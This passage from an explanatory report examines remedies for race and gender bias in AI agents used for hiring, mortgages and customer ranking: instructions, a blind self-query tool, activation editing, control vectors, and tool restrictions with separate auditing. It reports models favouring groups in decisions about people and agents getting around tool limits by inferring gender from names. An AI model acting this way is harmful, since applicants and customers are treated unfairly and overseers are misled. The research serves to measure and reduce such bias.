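| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted version, with the original still in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average preference for particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind answers. One reason is that they often made the models more likely to say yes to everyone. An auditor who compared only group averages could count this as an improvement.

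The remedy that worked was a tool that let the model question a fresh copy of itself. The copy saw only the message the model sent it. When that message was properly redacted, the model usually adopted the copy's answer, and no significant preference for any group remained.

The models used the tool on their own in at most 35% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender or to imagine not knowing them. GPT-4.1 never stated race or gender in its messages to the copy, but 18% to 33% of those messages contained gendered pronouns, as did 65% to 78% of Qwen's.

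Ordinary software could redact the file and question the copy every time, though this would take more computing and time. But a company with such software might as well send the agent only the redacted file, unless the agent needs the full record for something else, such as writing the letters.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks closed most of the college gap by holding the model's activations at a neutral point. Their method has four steps:

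1. **Average the groups.** Give the model texts about Black people and texts about White people, and average its activations for each group at every layer, or stage of calculation.
2. **Find the direction.** Subtract one average from the other, divide each component by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction along which the groups differ.
3. **Find the midpoint.** Work out where the two averages lie along that direction and take the point halfway between them.
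4. **Move every activation there.** As the model reads a résumé, set its position along the direction to the midpoint, at every word and every layer.

The last step uses this formula:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, v·u is the position of v along u, and b is the midpoint between the group averages. If the averages lie at 2 and 6, b is 4, so an activation at 5.5 moves back by 1.5. Its components at right angles to u don't change. The researchers made the same edit for gender. Setting the position to zero instead of b worked for two models but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

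The table gives results for the Meta test, averaged over the four instructions. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Change in MMLU score | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 points | 0.6 | −0.1 points | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 points | 0.2 | −3.7 points | 53.5% → 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 points | 0.5 | −1.1 points | 83.1% → 86.7% |
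| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 points | 0.5 | −0.5 points | 79.6% → 79.3% |

These are large improvements, but the averages slightly overstate them, because a gap favouring White candidates under one instruction cancels a gap favouring Black candidates under another. Under individual instructions, racial gaps of up to 3.2 points remained, and Gemma 3 12B's gender gap grew from 3.6 points to 5.4 under the third instruction.

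The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. Karvonen and Marks attribute this mainly to the correction of bias, but that doesn't seem to explain all of it. Before the edit, Gemma 3 12B accepted about 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Closing the gap alone should have produced a rate between those two, but the rate rose to 67%, so an employer would have to interview a quarter more people.

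Karvonen and Marks didn't test age, so there is no evidence that the method would help with an agent that prefers younger customers.

### Control vectors in mortgage decisions

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) used a related method on mortgages. Five open models set interest rates for 197 simulated applicants, each presented once as Black and once as White. In other runs, the applicant's university indicated race instead.

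The researchers found the direction for race using pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white", such as "A Black man was rejected for a loan." They extracted the main difference in the model's activations, called a control vector, and added a multiple of it while the model made its decisions. They tried strengths from −0.2 to 0.2 and kept the one that gave the smallest gap.

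The average gap shrank by 33% on average across models and tests, and by up to 70%. When the prompt included full financial details and stated the applicant's race, Mistral's gap fell from 14 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 3.9. The number of applicants whose rate depended on race fell from 52 to 19, and it did not reach zero in any test. In one test using universities, Mistral's average gap fell from 29.3 basis points to 16.1, but the number of applicants affected rose from 58 to 72.

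The benefit might be smaller for new applicants, because the researchers chose each strength using the same applicants they used to measure the benefit. The best strength also varied by model and task, so a lender would have to tune it again whenever either changed.

A more serious problem is that Cook and Kazinnik applied the vector to only one racial group at a time. A lender that did this would have to know or guess each applicant's race and then treat applicants differently because of it. Karvonen and Marks avoid this problem by applying their edit to every résumé in the same way.

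Editing a model's activations can also leave the trait recoverable. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared ways of switching gender in the activations of Llama 2 7B. The simpler methods made the original gender easier to detect: a newly trained classifier could recover it 78.1% of the time before any change and 89% to 99% of the time afterward. A stronger method reduced this to 63.3%, but it also lowered accuracy at recovering the person's profession by 6.7 points. That loss would matter to the furniture company if job titles predict sales.

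### Limiting what the agent can do

A company that can't edit the model can still restrict its tools. For the 200 leads, it could set these limits:

- The connection to the ad account has no age or gender fields, or rejects any call that fills them in.
- The ranking script runs on a file without names and can return only a row number and a score.
- A person has to approve any personal trait, such as "probably retired", before the agent can save it to a customer's record.

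These limits are untested as remedies for demographic inference. Meta already locks the age and gender settings on job ads, so such a lock is practical, but this doesn't show how an agent would respond to one.

The argument for reviewing saved traits is that mistakes spread. Panda and colleagues note that once a model has written down a trait, other systems may log it and act on it, creating a profile that the person can't inspect or correct. Catching a guess like "probably retired" in review is easier than finding every copy later.

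Each limit also blocks some legitimate work. The toy company needs a minimum age for its ads, and a German letter may need a title. A reviewer who has approved forty harmless notes in a day may not read the next one carefully.

The agent can also get around a limit without trying to. A script that can't create a gender column can still infer gender from names inside a formula, so the names have to be removed too. Locking an ad's demographic fields doesn't stop its picture from skewing its audience.

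### Can a company check for bias in a trait it can't see?

The central objection to removing traits is that a system blind to gender can't check itself for gender bias. If the furniture company has only row numbers, it can't tell whether purchase histories are lowering women's rankings. Christian and Mazor, whose own method depends on blindness, accept that knowing a trait can sometimes make a decision fairer.

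The solution is to let the auditor use information that the agent doesn't have. Leininger and colleagues predicted gender only to test whether the résumés revealed it, not to rank anyone. Datta and colleagues' method makes the same separation, since their checker needs data on the protected trait but the program it examines doesn't. If the checker finds a proxy that people judge unacceptable, a repair algorithm can remove it.

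For the 200 leads, the auditor could keep row numbers and estimated genders in a separate table that the agent can't access, compare the table with the agent's ranking, and report only group totals. A conventional name classifier may be safer for these estimates than a cautious language model, which can refuse more often for some groups than for others.

An auditor who knows people's demographic traits can still miss the use of a proxy for them. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that offers loans to people in White neighbourhoods, and also to people elsewhere who have shown little interest in borrowing. An auditor who compared offers by race would find no gap, and would have to examine the bank's program to discover that it uses postcodes as a proxy for race.

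The separation also has to be maintained in practice. One recruitment company failed to do this when it let recruiters filter candidates by inferred gender and ethnicity. In Europe, keeping estimates of people's race requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, even if they are stored securely.

Correcting a gap may also require knowing the trait. The furniture company could correct the gap using overall measurements, as Meta's Variance Reduction System does. If the auditor reported that women were ranking too low, the company could change the script or the data without telling the agent any customer's gender. Imana and colleagues found that Meta's system usually cost advertisers more than splitting the budget.
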